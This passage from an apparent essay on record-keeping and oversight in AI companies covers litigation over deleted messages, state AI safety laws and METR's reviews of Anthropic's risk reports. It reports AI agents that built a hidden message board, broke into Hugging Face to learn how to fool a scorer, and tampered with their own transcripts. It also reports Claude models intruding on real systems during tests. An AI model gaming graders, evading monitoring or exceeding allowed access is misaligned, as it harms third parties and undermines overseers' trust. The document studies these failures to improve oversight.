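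If he remembers correctly, the lack of an instruction to preserve documents is harder to explain as a security measure. xAI could have kept the relevant messages in an encrypted archive that only its lawyers could open. That would have protected its plans from competitors almost as well as deletion, and the court could still have examined the messages.

The start of xAI's duty to preserve messages is less clear than OpenAI suggests. OpenAI argues that the duty covered messages sent after 10 June 2024, when Apple and OpenAI announced their arrangement and Musk threatened to ban Apple devices from his companies. His threat was an angry complaint, but not obviously a plan to sue. He publicly promised "immediate legal action" only in August 2025, after the finance chief had left, though companies usually prepare a lawsuit before they announce one. The earlier case against OpenAI was also pending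 throughout the finance chief's time at xAI, so xAI had to keep anything relevant to that case. Messages comparing Grok with ChatGPT may well have qualified.

In November 2025, OpenAI asked the plaintiffs, including xAI, to admit that their executives and employees, including Musk, had used disappearing messages to discuss matters relevant to the case. On 8 December they declined to answer, objecting that the question wasn't relevant. On 31 December they denied the request because, they said, they weren't currently aware of any such messages. OpenAI replied that nobody could be aware of messages that had already disappeared. Under Rule 36, which governs these requests, a party may cite a lack of knowledge only if it states that it has made a reasonable inquiry, and OpenAI said that xAI hadn't described any such inquiry.

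xAI's lawyers may have been telling the truth. Once the messages are gone, a company can search honestly, find nothing, and be unable to say whether there was ever anything to find. This is why OpenAI's question about past use of the apps was more useful than a demand for the messages themselves.

The brief also cites the 2022 litigation over Musk's purchase of Twitter, in which a Delaware court concluded that people holding relevant messages had probably let Signal delete some of them. The finding makes it harder for Musk to say he didn't know about the problem, though it doesn't establish what happened at xAI.

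For now, OpenAI asked for fairly moderate remedies. It wanted the court to treat the disputed facts as admitted, order X and xAI to either stop using disappearing messages for business or preserve them in full, and appoint a neutral forensic inspector. The court could consider harsher penalties once it knew more.

### What the judges decided

Law360's *X Corp. et al v. Apple Inc. et al*, a list of headlines from the case up to 13 May 2026, includes no ruling on the deletion motion. Later coverage concerns Musk's emails and messages. MLex's *OpenAI says US judge should reject X's objection to producing Musk messages* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's count in late May, the plaintiffs had produced ten emails written by Musk, two of his text exchanges, and no Signal or XChat messages. X replied that Musk isn't a plaintiff and that nobody was refusing to cooperate, according to MLex's *X Corp.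 defends objection to producing Musk messages in US antitrust suit* (2026). X's reply addresses the complaint about access to Musk's accounts, not the accusation that xAI deleted evidence.

Judge Mark Pittman then required X and xAI to produce relevant emails from Musk's Tesla and SpaceX accounts, because there was reason to believe Musk used them for the plaintiffs' business. 9to5Mac's *Court orders Elon Musk to turn over Tesla and SpaceX emails* quotes the judge's finding that xAI's chief financial officer had sent financial updates to Musk's SpaceX address, but doesn't name the officer. If he was the same man who swore that he discussed business with Musk exclusively on Signal and XChat, the emails somewhat weaken his statement. If he was a successor, they suggest only that some of xAI's business reached Musk by email.

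The question may still come before a judge. In September xAI dropped its claims against Apple but kept those against OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*).

### Apple's accusation against OpenAI

By then OpenAI was facing a similar accusation itself. In July 2026 Apple sued it, claiming that OpenAI had used former Apple employees to obtain secrets about unreleased hardware. The case centres on Chang Liu, an iPhone engineer who moved to OpenAI in January and kept using his Apple-issued MacBook. *Apple Accuses OpenAI of Destroying Evidence in Exchange of Barbs* (Welch, 2026) describes a filing of 31 August in which Apple said an initial examination of the laptop had found evidence that Liu had "sent instructions for destroying evidence to an OpenAI colleague who confirmed she would comply".

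OpenAI's reported response was mostly about the documents rather than the deletion. OpenAI said that Liu had opened Apple's files to help people who still worked there, that the files were irrelevant to his work at OpenAI, and that Apple's "sloppy procedures" had contributed to the problem. According to Axios' *Apple, OpenAI legal fight keeps escalating. How we got here*, OpenAI had earlier said it wasn't aware of evidence supporting Apple's allegations. The judge was due to hear arguments on 1 October about whether to restrict OpenAI's use of the disputed information while the case continues.

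If Apple has described the message fairly, it is worse than a seven-day timer, because someone who asks a colleague to destroy evidence has chosen what should disappear, while a timer deletes everything in a channel, helpful or not. But "instructions for destroying evidence" is Apple's description, and how bad the message is depends largely on what Liu actually wrote and when. An employee may also delete things to protect himself, without his employer's knowledge.

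Stray copies make written secrets hard to protect and evidence hard to get rid of. Whatever the colleague destroyed, the message to her apparently survived on the laptop, which Apple owned.

### Keeping a record without handing it over

Courts limit what a competitor's lawyers can obtain, which may reassure researchers who reasonably worry that anything they write will be handed over. In January 2026 Hal Ray, the magistrate judge in the Texas case, denied xAI access to OpenAI's source code. MacTech's *OpenAI has accused Elon Musk’s xAI of using messaging apps* (2026) quotes his reasoning that the code was irrelevant to xAI's claims and that anyone seeking such sensitive material must first have tried to make their case without it.

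The court also denied xAI's request to have OpenAI search the documents of its former head of alignment, Jan Leike. Leike hadn't worked on the Apple arrangement, and the judge thought his documents were minimally relevant, if at all. Suing an AI company doesn't automatically give a litigant access to its safety team's files.

When a party must share information, lawyers can restrict who reads it. xAI marked its first answers about disappearing messages "outside counsel's eyes only", which limits them to OpenAI's outside lawyers. This restriction resembles the sealed annex for Project Lantern, the imaginary team of eight with a cheaper training method. Such a label might let lawyers examine the decision to use the method without giving the method to a rival's engineers.

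These protections have limits. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) describes a copyright case in which OpenAI objected to producing a sample of 20 million user conversations. The judges weighed the users' privacy against the logs' relevance and ordered OpenAI to hand over all of them, with the users' identities removed. If a dangerous method is central to a lawsuit, a team should expect at least a few outsiders to see it.

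### Tests a research team could apply to itself

The court cases suggest some ways for a team to check its own motives before a judge has to.

A team could begin by listing the subjects it deletes. If it deletes complaints about a director, or the mere fact that a model failed a test, sooner than pathogen protocols or settings for faster training, it is probably choosing what to delete by legal risk. Most of the subjects that xAI's finance chief listed look like business secrets, which a company may want to protect but which pose little danger to the public.

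A team that writes down its deletion rule and its reasons before any dispute can also show later that it wasn't reacting to one. Conjecture published its policy in 2022, so anyone can see what it was worried about at the time. The finance chief says he learned xAI's practice from an investor, and nobody can easily date or check an instruction given that way. An early date isn't conclusive, since a company can adopt a convenient rule years before it needs one. The date means even less when a company is constantly in court, and OpenAI counts more than 1,000 cases in five years involving Musk and his companies.

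A team should also look at what remains after it deletes something. If Project Lantern destroyed its training settings but kept its decision note, a board could still judge the people involved. Keeping the settings and deleting the objections would protect its managers and leave the public exposed. According to the finance chief, xAI's senior leaders let most of their business conversations disappear. The company kept its code, as every software company must, so this doesn't prove bad faith, but a policy aimed at dangerous technical information would have produced a different result.

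The team needs a way to stop the automatic deletion of messages. It could name someone outside the project to pause every deletion timer when the company's lawyers expect a dispute, including timers on personal phones that staff use for work. It could test this by issuing a mock notice and checking eight days later whether the previous week's messages are still there. In March 2025 a federal judge in Washington required government officials to preserve Signal messages and file declarations explaining the steps they had taken. A company could ask its managers for similar written statements without a court order.

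A team that never writes anything down passes most of these tests too easily, because it has nothing to delete. For such a team, it is better to check whether people change how they communicate when a subject becomes awkward. Engineers are probably following a security rule if they discuss every training method aloud, but probably not if they write freely about training methods and start phoning each other about a failed safety test after a lawyer's letter arrives.

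### How an honest policy could fail

Material can be both dangerous and incriminating. Suppose a tester finds a set of prompts that gets a model to give useful help with a pathogen, and the company deletes them to keep them from spreading. A year later, someone uses the released model to hurt people. The prompts would have been among the best evidence of what the company knew, so their absence would look very bad for the company. It would be better off if it had given a copy to a government AI safety institute before deleting its own, as McCaslin and colleagues' advice on hazardous test details would allow.

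Honest teams also tighten their rules at times that look suspicious. Companies often improve security just after a break-in, which is also when they have the most reason to expect lawsuits and investigations. If a company introduces disappearing messages then, it may be impossible to tell from the timing whether it wants to prevent another theft or keep evidence from a court. It can reduce the doubt by preserving all existing records and applying the new timer only to messages unrelated to the break-in.

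Separating decisions from technical detail doesn't always work either. If a researcher's objection depends on how a dangerous step worked, a team that bans sealed annexes will lose the record of her reasons when it removes the dangerous detail.

Pausing deletion also creates a security risk. A lawsuit can last for years, and the company may have to keep instructions it would rather destroy. It can move them to a single encrypted copy off the network and ask the court for permission to destroy the most dangerous parts once both sides' experts have examined them. If the judge refuses, the company has to guard the file until the case ends rather than delete it and explain afterwards.

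The milder half of Rule 37(e) gives some protection to a small team that makes an honest mistake, perhaps because nobody realised that an angry email was the start of a lawsuit. The team would still want to persuade a judge that the mistake was honest, and a log of deletions would help. Each entry would give the date, the general type of material, the rule that required the deletion and the person who carried it out, which would tell a thief very little.

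## What investigators could establish after something went wrong

A team finds out how good its records are when something goes wrong and people who weren't there have to reconstruct what happened. OpenAI has been through this twice. In November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the company took him back within days. Investigators had to work out what people had told each other and why they acted. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into another company during a test. This time investigators could read records of most of what the agents did, along with much of their reasoning.

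### A memo sent by disappearing email

Before the dismissal, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, sent three independent directors a 52-page memo in which he accused Altman of lying and of setting his executives against one another. In October 2025 Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had sent the memo using a form of disappearing email because he worried that it would leak. He said he hadn't sent it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions with the directors.

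An investigator can't infer much from the use of disappearing messages alone. OpenAI accuses xAI's executives of using them to keep evidence from a court. Sutskever used the same kind of tool to complain about his boss, and someone who reports a powerful colleague can reasonably fear that the report will spread before anybody acts on it.

The memo survived after the email was gone, and it became an exhibit in the lawsuit. Sutskever had also written a critical memo about Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. When Musk's lawyer asked whether any version of that memo still existed, Sutskever's lawyer said she believed various lawyers had a copy, and Sutskever confirmed that his own did. His lawyer told him not to reveal anything he had learned from his lawyers about who else might have one. Nobody in that exchange mentioned a copy held by OpenAI or by the directors who had received the memo. A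 board that wants to rely on a complaint later should keep its own copy rather than depend on the person who complained to preserve it.

Sutskever's memory had faded after two years. He thought one of the directors, Adam D'Angelo, had most likely asked him for the memo, but he couldn't recall when. He remembered only being asked something like whether he had screenshots. He thought he had probably shown the finished memo to Mira Murati, the executive who had given him most of the screenshots.

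The written memo also helped the people it criticised. A lawyer on OpenAI's side asked Sutskever where particular claims in it came from. A claim about Altman's previous job had come from Murati, who had apparently heard it from another executive. Sutskever hadn't checked it with that executive, and said it hadn't occurred to him to check a similar claim about Brockman. He said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is in such matters. If he had made his claims to the directors only in conversation, he could have forgotten or softened the weaker ones, and the lawyer would have had much less to test.

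### Thirty thousand documents and a short summary

In December 2023 a committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. According to OpenAI, the firm read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives, but the public received only a summary of about 400 words.

WilmerHale found that the old board removed Altman because it had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but hurriedly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

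These findings are useful, and some are unflattering to the people who made the decision. But the summary gives none of the evidence behind them. It also doesn't address Sutskever's accusations one by one, so an outsider can't tell whether WilmerHale found them false, true but not serious enough, or impossible to settle.

The *New Yorker* reported in April 2026 that WilmerHale never produced a written report. OpenAI's summary mentions only that the firm briefed the committee several times, which fits the magazine's account but doesn't confirm it.

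There is a reasonable defence of doing without a report. The committee had to decide whether Altman and Brockman should stay, and it could do that after questioning the lawyers in person. A report would have described what employees said about their chief executive, perhaps in ways that identified the employees. Musk's lawyers might also have tried to obtain it. People who expect their statements to be disclosed may tell investigators less.

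The defence is strongest for the committee members who heard the briefings. OpenAI announced three new directors on the same day as the findings. Unless WilmerHale wrote something fuller for the board, those directors would have had to rely on the summary and their colleagues' memories. If a similar complaint came up in 2027, a new committee might have to repeat much of the work. A written report open only to directors would have avoided this while still protecting the witnesses from most readers.

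Journalists filled part of the gap. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) describes memos compiled by several OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026), a podcast interview with the New Yorker reporters, gives the length of their article as about 16,000 words. Private documents that employees wrote at the time have therefore given the public more detail than the official review did. But reporters choose which passages to quote, and they can't make anyone answer questions under oath.

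A court can compel people to produce records, including very personal ones. One ordered Brockman to produce his private journal. A journal may be better evidence of someone's reasons than minutes are, because the writer isn't usually trying to persuade colleagues. But it gives only one person's view, and OpenAI could hardly have planned on having it. Other executives may well decide not to keep a journal, which would leave the next investigator with only the official documents.

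### What the logs showed about Hugging Face

ExploitGym is a set of 898 exercises that test how well an AI model can break into software. In July 2026 OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now public, and on a research model that it never intended to release. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to leave each other messages. Between 11 and 13 July, hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

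OpenAI took about a week to learn of the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attacker had reached any of OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's technical report explains how the two companies made the connection. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity led OpenAI to investigate its own research systems. Its staff found login credentials for Hugging Face among the files they had preserved. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which said it had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. Each company had kept its own records and could not have edited the other's, so the match was very strong evidence.

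OpenAI then let in three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned in six days on the premises. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

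The researchers worked mainly from a copy of the agents' message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. From these sources, the researchers established that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They could identify the agent that started the board and the one that handed out much of the early work. They could also follow, almost hour by hour, how agents left other projects to join in.

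From the transcripts, the researchers also concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how an automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents already had a way to produce the right answers to their exercises, but they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's own report, published the same day, instead describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions.

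The two explanations call for different fixes. If the agents wanted the answers, OpenAI could reduce the temptation by guarding the answers better. If they already had the answers and wanted to hide how they got them, better guarding would do little. Readers know about the second explanation because outsiders saw the raw transcripts and could publish a conclusion that differed from the company's.

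The outside researchers also got better evidence by pointing out a flaw in the first set of transcripts. OpenAI had selected those transcripts, about 285 of them, by searching for signs of the intrusion, which can miss agents that helped in less obvious ways. OpenAI then invited the researchers back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, many of them new, chosen by a simpler search for any agent that had interacted with the board. The researchers picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They estimated that their set covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

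Investigators of human disputes could also use this method. For instance, WilmerHale could have picked a hundred emails at random from the board's correspondence and checked whether they were among the firm's 30,000 documents. OpenAI's summary doesn't explain how WilmerHale or OpenAI selected those documents.

### What the outside researchers couldn't determine

Three people working twelve hours a day for six days would have had about ten minutes for each transcript, and many transcripts were far too long to read in that time. Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents made mistakes that the researchers sometimes took a while to catch. In one case, an agent under investigation had sent Hugging Face a harmful change to its code with an innocent description, and the AI summary didn't make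 clear that this was deceptive. The researchers saw no sign that Sol had lied to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

The agents had also tried to falsify the records. They expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to alter them. About 7% of the transcripts contained some faked entries, and all the fakes the researchers found were small, obvious experiments. The researchers thought it unlikely that agents had changed the message board much, but they couldn't rule it out, because agents had gained control of the system that held it the day before OpenAI copied it.

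Ordinary logs are usually hard for the people they record to edit. Someone who opens a door with a badge, for example, can't easily change the door's log. If AI agents can reach the records of their own behaviour, a company needs to keep a second copy somewhere they can't. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed with agents' records of their actions changed the logs its graders and monitors use, which is reassuring if it checked the places where tampering could have happened.

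The researchers could not examine some of the earlier history. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May on a server that OpenAI took offline on 5 July. OpenAI says it preserved that server's storage, but the replacement server started empty, and the researchers saw only one transcript from before the switch. For the days between that transcript and the switch, they relied on OpenAI's assurance that they weren't missing any critical steps.

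The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, though they could ask for more data and several times got it. They also couldn't question the research model that had done most of the damage, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, compared with over a hundred in the private version. The investigators state that, except where they noted it, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions. They also admit that they wrote with future investigations in mind, because a company that regretted letting them in might discourage others from doing the same.

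The most important limit was the list of questions. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven, covering which models were involved, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together and whether the exercises had encouraged them. The agreement left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how well the company had investigated. The Decoder reports that METR had earlier argued for a broader investigation that would trace misbehaviour back to particular training runs and judge whether a developer's planned fixes would work. METR accepted that this could take weeks or months and that a narrower first investigation could provide basic facts sooner. OpenAI discusses the training in its own report, but the outside investigators didn't check those claims.

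### Anthropic's late discovery

Anthropic began a review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and by the next day it had found the three break-ins by its models, the earliest of which dated from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the review covered the 141,006 runs in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, could have got online, and that most of them were harmless.

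Anthropic could find these cases because it had kept the transcripts. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment it was using, noticed the break-ins when they happened, and neither did the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after a month, the April case would probably have stayed unknown, and Anthropic couldn't have warned the victim that Claude had taken credentials and reached a database of real customer or business records.

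The transcripts also showed that the three models had behaved differently. One realised that its target was real and carried on. Another suspected that it was on the open internet, then convinced itself otherwise. The newest stopped when it concluded that the target was real, though later than Anthropic would have liked. A log of network connections would have recorded the three intrusions but not these differences. A model's written reasoning may not fully explain why it acts, but few human suspects leave investigators such a detailed record.

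Anthropic's first search, which used AI agents to look through the transcripts quickly, missed a set in which models also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while gathering files for METR, which was going to review the incidents. It contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic had had the evidence for about seven months, and it found the case partly because an outsider had asked to see the files.

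Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company found no further cases, while SecurityWeek reports only that the company found none of comparable or greater severity, which does not rule out smaller incidents.

Investigators can't tell from Claude's transcripts why it had internet access. According to its instructions, it had none. Anthropic attributes the error to a misunderstanding with Irregular, but doesn't say who misunderstood what. If anyone recorded the answer, it would be in a contract, a set-up document or an email between engineers.

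### Why nobody stopped the test

OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack has a similar gap. It gives the exact time of the agents' first message, 17:06 on 12 May. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test in which agents were leaving each other messages. The people on call advised that OpenAI didn't need to stop the test.

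OpenAI gives no reason for that advice. On 4 July the agents' activity overwhelmed the server, and the next day responders found that agents had taken control of it. The incident response leaders still didn't know about the message board, or at least didn't grasp its importance, although other staff had seen it weeks before. OpenAI approved a restart on 7 July, and the agents were sending messages again the following day. The report doesn't identify who approved the restart or what they knew about the earlier warnings.

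Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed these signals or failed to act on them. Missing a signal calls for better alarms, while mistakenly deciding to accept one may call for different people, or different pressures on them. The minute-by-minute timeline doesn't help much in telling these mistakes apart, because it omits the advice of 27 June, which appears only in the text of the report.

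The advice may have been sensible. On 27 June the staff may have thought that the agents were confined to OpenAI's research network, and ExploitGym is supposed to make models try to break into things. They may also have had a stream of false alarms that week. OpenAI may have all this in writing and have left it out of the report, since it says the report concentrates on technical lessons and that it is reviewing its incident response separately. Lawyers were involved from early on and might have preferred not to publish an employee's reasons before anyone had sued. The public can't tell whether there were reasons like these or whether somebody made the decision in a hurry and never explained it.

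A useful record of the decision could have been very short. One of the people on call might have written: "Agents in a hacking test are leaving each other notes. We see no sign that they have left the research network. Stopping now would lose two days of results. Check again on Monday." This note is invented, but 27 June was a Saturday, and a reminder to check on Monday might have made somebody look. By that Monday, the agents could run their own programs on the server.

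An entry like that would be nearly useless to a thief, but the agents' transcripts contain working methods for breaking into real companies. A rule like Conjecture's would have discouraged writing the note without removing the transcripts.

OpenAI plans to change how it handles such alarms. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, it expects them to pause the activity. It also plans to define which behaviour requires escalation, how staff should escalate it, which teams must respond, and who may stop a test or approve restarting it. None of these four items requires anyone to record why they let a test continue. With pausing as the default, there should be fewer such decisions, and writing two sentences about each would take very little time.

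## How outsiders can check work that cannot be published

Investigators usually start work after harm has occurred. Regulators, auditors and outside evaluators would like to check a company's safety work earlier, but they can't expect the company to publish everything. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of what the company knows could help malicious actors and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive.

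The usual approach is to let a few outsiders read the full text and report their conclusions to the public. How far the public should trust those conclusions depends on how much the outsiders saw, who decided what to leave out, how long the company keeps the full text, and what happens if it refuses to show it.

### What the law makes companies keep

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. It covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new model.

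The developer decides what to remove from these documents. According to AGORA's unofficial copy of *California SB 53* (2025), it may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the redacted text for five years.

SB 53 doesn't give anyone outside the company a standing right to read that text. The developer writes a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally and sends it to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. Only officials with a specific need to know may read these summaries, and the public can't obtain them through a records request.

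The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, hides an incident, makes a misleading statement or breaks its own framework. The penalty clause doesn't list deleting the unredacted text early. A court might still punish that, but the omission is odd because the law relies on companies to keep their own evidence.

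New York's RAISE Act started out stricter. The version the governor signed in December 2025 required large developers to keep unredacted safety protocols for five years and make them available to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). It also required an annual independent audit. But the governor had negotiated changes with lawmakers, and she signed the amendment in March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* recounts.

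The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's redaction clause almost word for word. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and repeat offenders risk penalties of up to $3 million. However, the amendments removed the audit and the explicit right to read the full protocols.

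Both states define a critical safety incident narrowly. A model's escape from its developer's control counts only if somebody is hurt. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test meant to provoke it. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and began in a hacking test, so it's unclear whether either law would have required a report.

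Illinois went further with SB 315, which became law in 2026. From January 2028, large developers there must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither of the other two states requires this, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the developer may impose confidentiality and security rules.

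McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, describes rules under which the developer keeps a full copy of the audit report for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterwards. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency. The auditor may therefore be the only outsider who has read the full report.

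The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) gives a regulator more direct access. Companies sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories keep their model documentation for ten years after releasing a model, and the EU's AI Office can ask to see it.

| Rules | Who outside can read the full text | How long the company keeps it | What refusing can cost |
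|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Nobody by standing right | Five years | Up to $1 million per violation, though the clause doesn't mention deletion |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Nobody by standing right | Five years | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, with the same gap |
| Illinois, SB 315 (audits from 2028) | The auditor | Five years for redacted passages, longer for the audit report | Civil penalties |
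| EU code of practice | The AI Office, on request | Ten years after release | Possible fines under the AI Act |

### Keeping a record and creating one

A law can require a company to keep its documents but leave it free to write very few. SB 53's five-year retention rule covers the text that a developer redacts from a published document. If a director explains aloud why he is releasing a model despite a failed test, there is no text for the rule to cover. His company can publish its framework and summaries without redactions and comply with the rule, even if nobody recorded his explanation.

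The original RAISE Act came closer to dealing with this. According to Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight*, it required records detailed enough for a regulator to review and an independent auditor to check, so recording only a conclusion wouldn't have met the requirement. The European code is the clearest of the four. It requires companies whose models pose the most serious risks to keep track of the key decisions they make in assessing and reducing those risks. They don't have to collect this material in one place until the AI Office asks for it, so emails and minutes would be enough.

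SB 53 lets companies make binding promises about the records they keep. A framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model, and the attorney general can penalise a large developer for breaking its framework. If a large developer promises in its framework to record who approved each release, why, and who disagreed, that promise becomes enforceable. Unfortunately, this also gives companies a reason to promise less. A company that drops such a promise must at least publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

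Audits may have a similar effect. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the Illinois auditor must assess the developer's internal controls. If the only control on dangerous experiments is the head of safety's spoken approval, the auditor can't tell whether she approved forty last year or none. A competent auditor would probably report that as a weakness, and the company would start writing the approvals down.

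### What METR saw of Anthropic's sabotage report

Outside review has so far gone furthest where no law required it. In October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assessed whether two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, might secretly sabotage the company's work or someone else's and so help cause a catastrophe. The report concluded that the risk was very low but not zero. It described the exercise as practice for obligations that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy might later impose.

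Anthropic gave a small team at METR its unredacted sabotage risk report, the planned public version, an internal review, and samples of test data. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judged the redactions by what kind of material they covered, whether the stated reasons for them were good, whether they fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether the missing text mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

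The redactions were fairly small and covered technical details of how Anthropic filters its training data and trains its models, how one generation differs from the next, and the state of its internal research. METR agreed that publishing these details could help competitors and would add little to public understanding. It made one exception, for information showing that the newer models weren't dramatically more capable than older ones, and recommended that Anthropic summarise it. The final public version describes the kind of estimate METR had seen but omits the number. Anthropic also marked each redaction in place, so readers could see that the rest of the text was intact.

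METR's questions were at least as useful as its access. METR gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm in writing, including one about whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure could teach a model to hide its reasons instead of changing them. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Anthropic's own staff hadn't caught the mistake, and the company doesn't seem to have been hiding anything.

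METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat and let METR contact them and others privately. By the time METR published, it had interviewed one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the written answers. The forum post *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report* praised this as a good way to calm fears that developers lie about their safety testing. One interview is weak evidence against such lying, but the method could work well if the reviewer chose ten people to interview.

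Other limits were harder to fix. METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's figures for how much more computing power had effectively gone into the newer model, and it couldn't publish the answers to its list of assumptions. Under a confidentiality agreement, Anthropic read the review before publication but made no changes.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought some of the reasoning was overconfident. It recommended that Anthropic put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents and share them with reviewers. If a company's staff don't write down worrying incidents, its report that there were none is weak evidence.

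A second review, in March 2026, covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. This time METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) went through all five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four of them as intellectual property, but METR thought one of these was only commercially sensitive. Anthropic had labelled the fifth "public safety", and METR would have added operational security. METR also thought that Anthropic could publish part of one passage with little downside. These corrections are small, but a company deciding alone would be unlikely to make them.

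The same review shows why it helps to keep people's first answers. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether the model could, with better tools, replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and it reported that none of them believed so. According to its published description of the model, three had first answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible, but all five changed their minds after Anthropic followed up with them. METR suspected that the follow-up might have put pressure on them, a concern it couldn't have raised if Anthropic had recorded only the final count.

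Readers still had to take much on trust, because METR withdrew or softened several objections after correspondence with Anthropic that the public can't see. METR marked where this happened and listed the objections it had removed, two of which it had considered significant. In May, METR (2026) similarly published both its original review of a section of Anthropic's February Risk Report and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences.

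During the March review, Anthropic had a general right to veto publication. METR wants to limit that right to redactions in future. In its current Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises that, in some circumstances, outside experts will receive a full or minimally redacted Risk Report and publish their assessment of it. Anthropic still decides what to redact. If it broke the promise, it would probably face no legal penalty unless it had also included the promise in the framework that SB 53 requires.

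### Evaluators inside the companies

Reviewing a finished report is a weak check because the company wrote the report. Testing a finished model also has limits. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's monitoring and habits, which outsiders can't learn from the model alone. Apollo tests models for deceptive behaviour and wants to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this argument. But OpenAI's history supports the argument, because staff first saw agents using the message board in May.

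On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The accord promises independent external auditors or evaluators, but it is voluntary, and the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see and publish (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*).

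Anthropic began in October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access.

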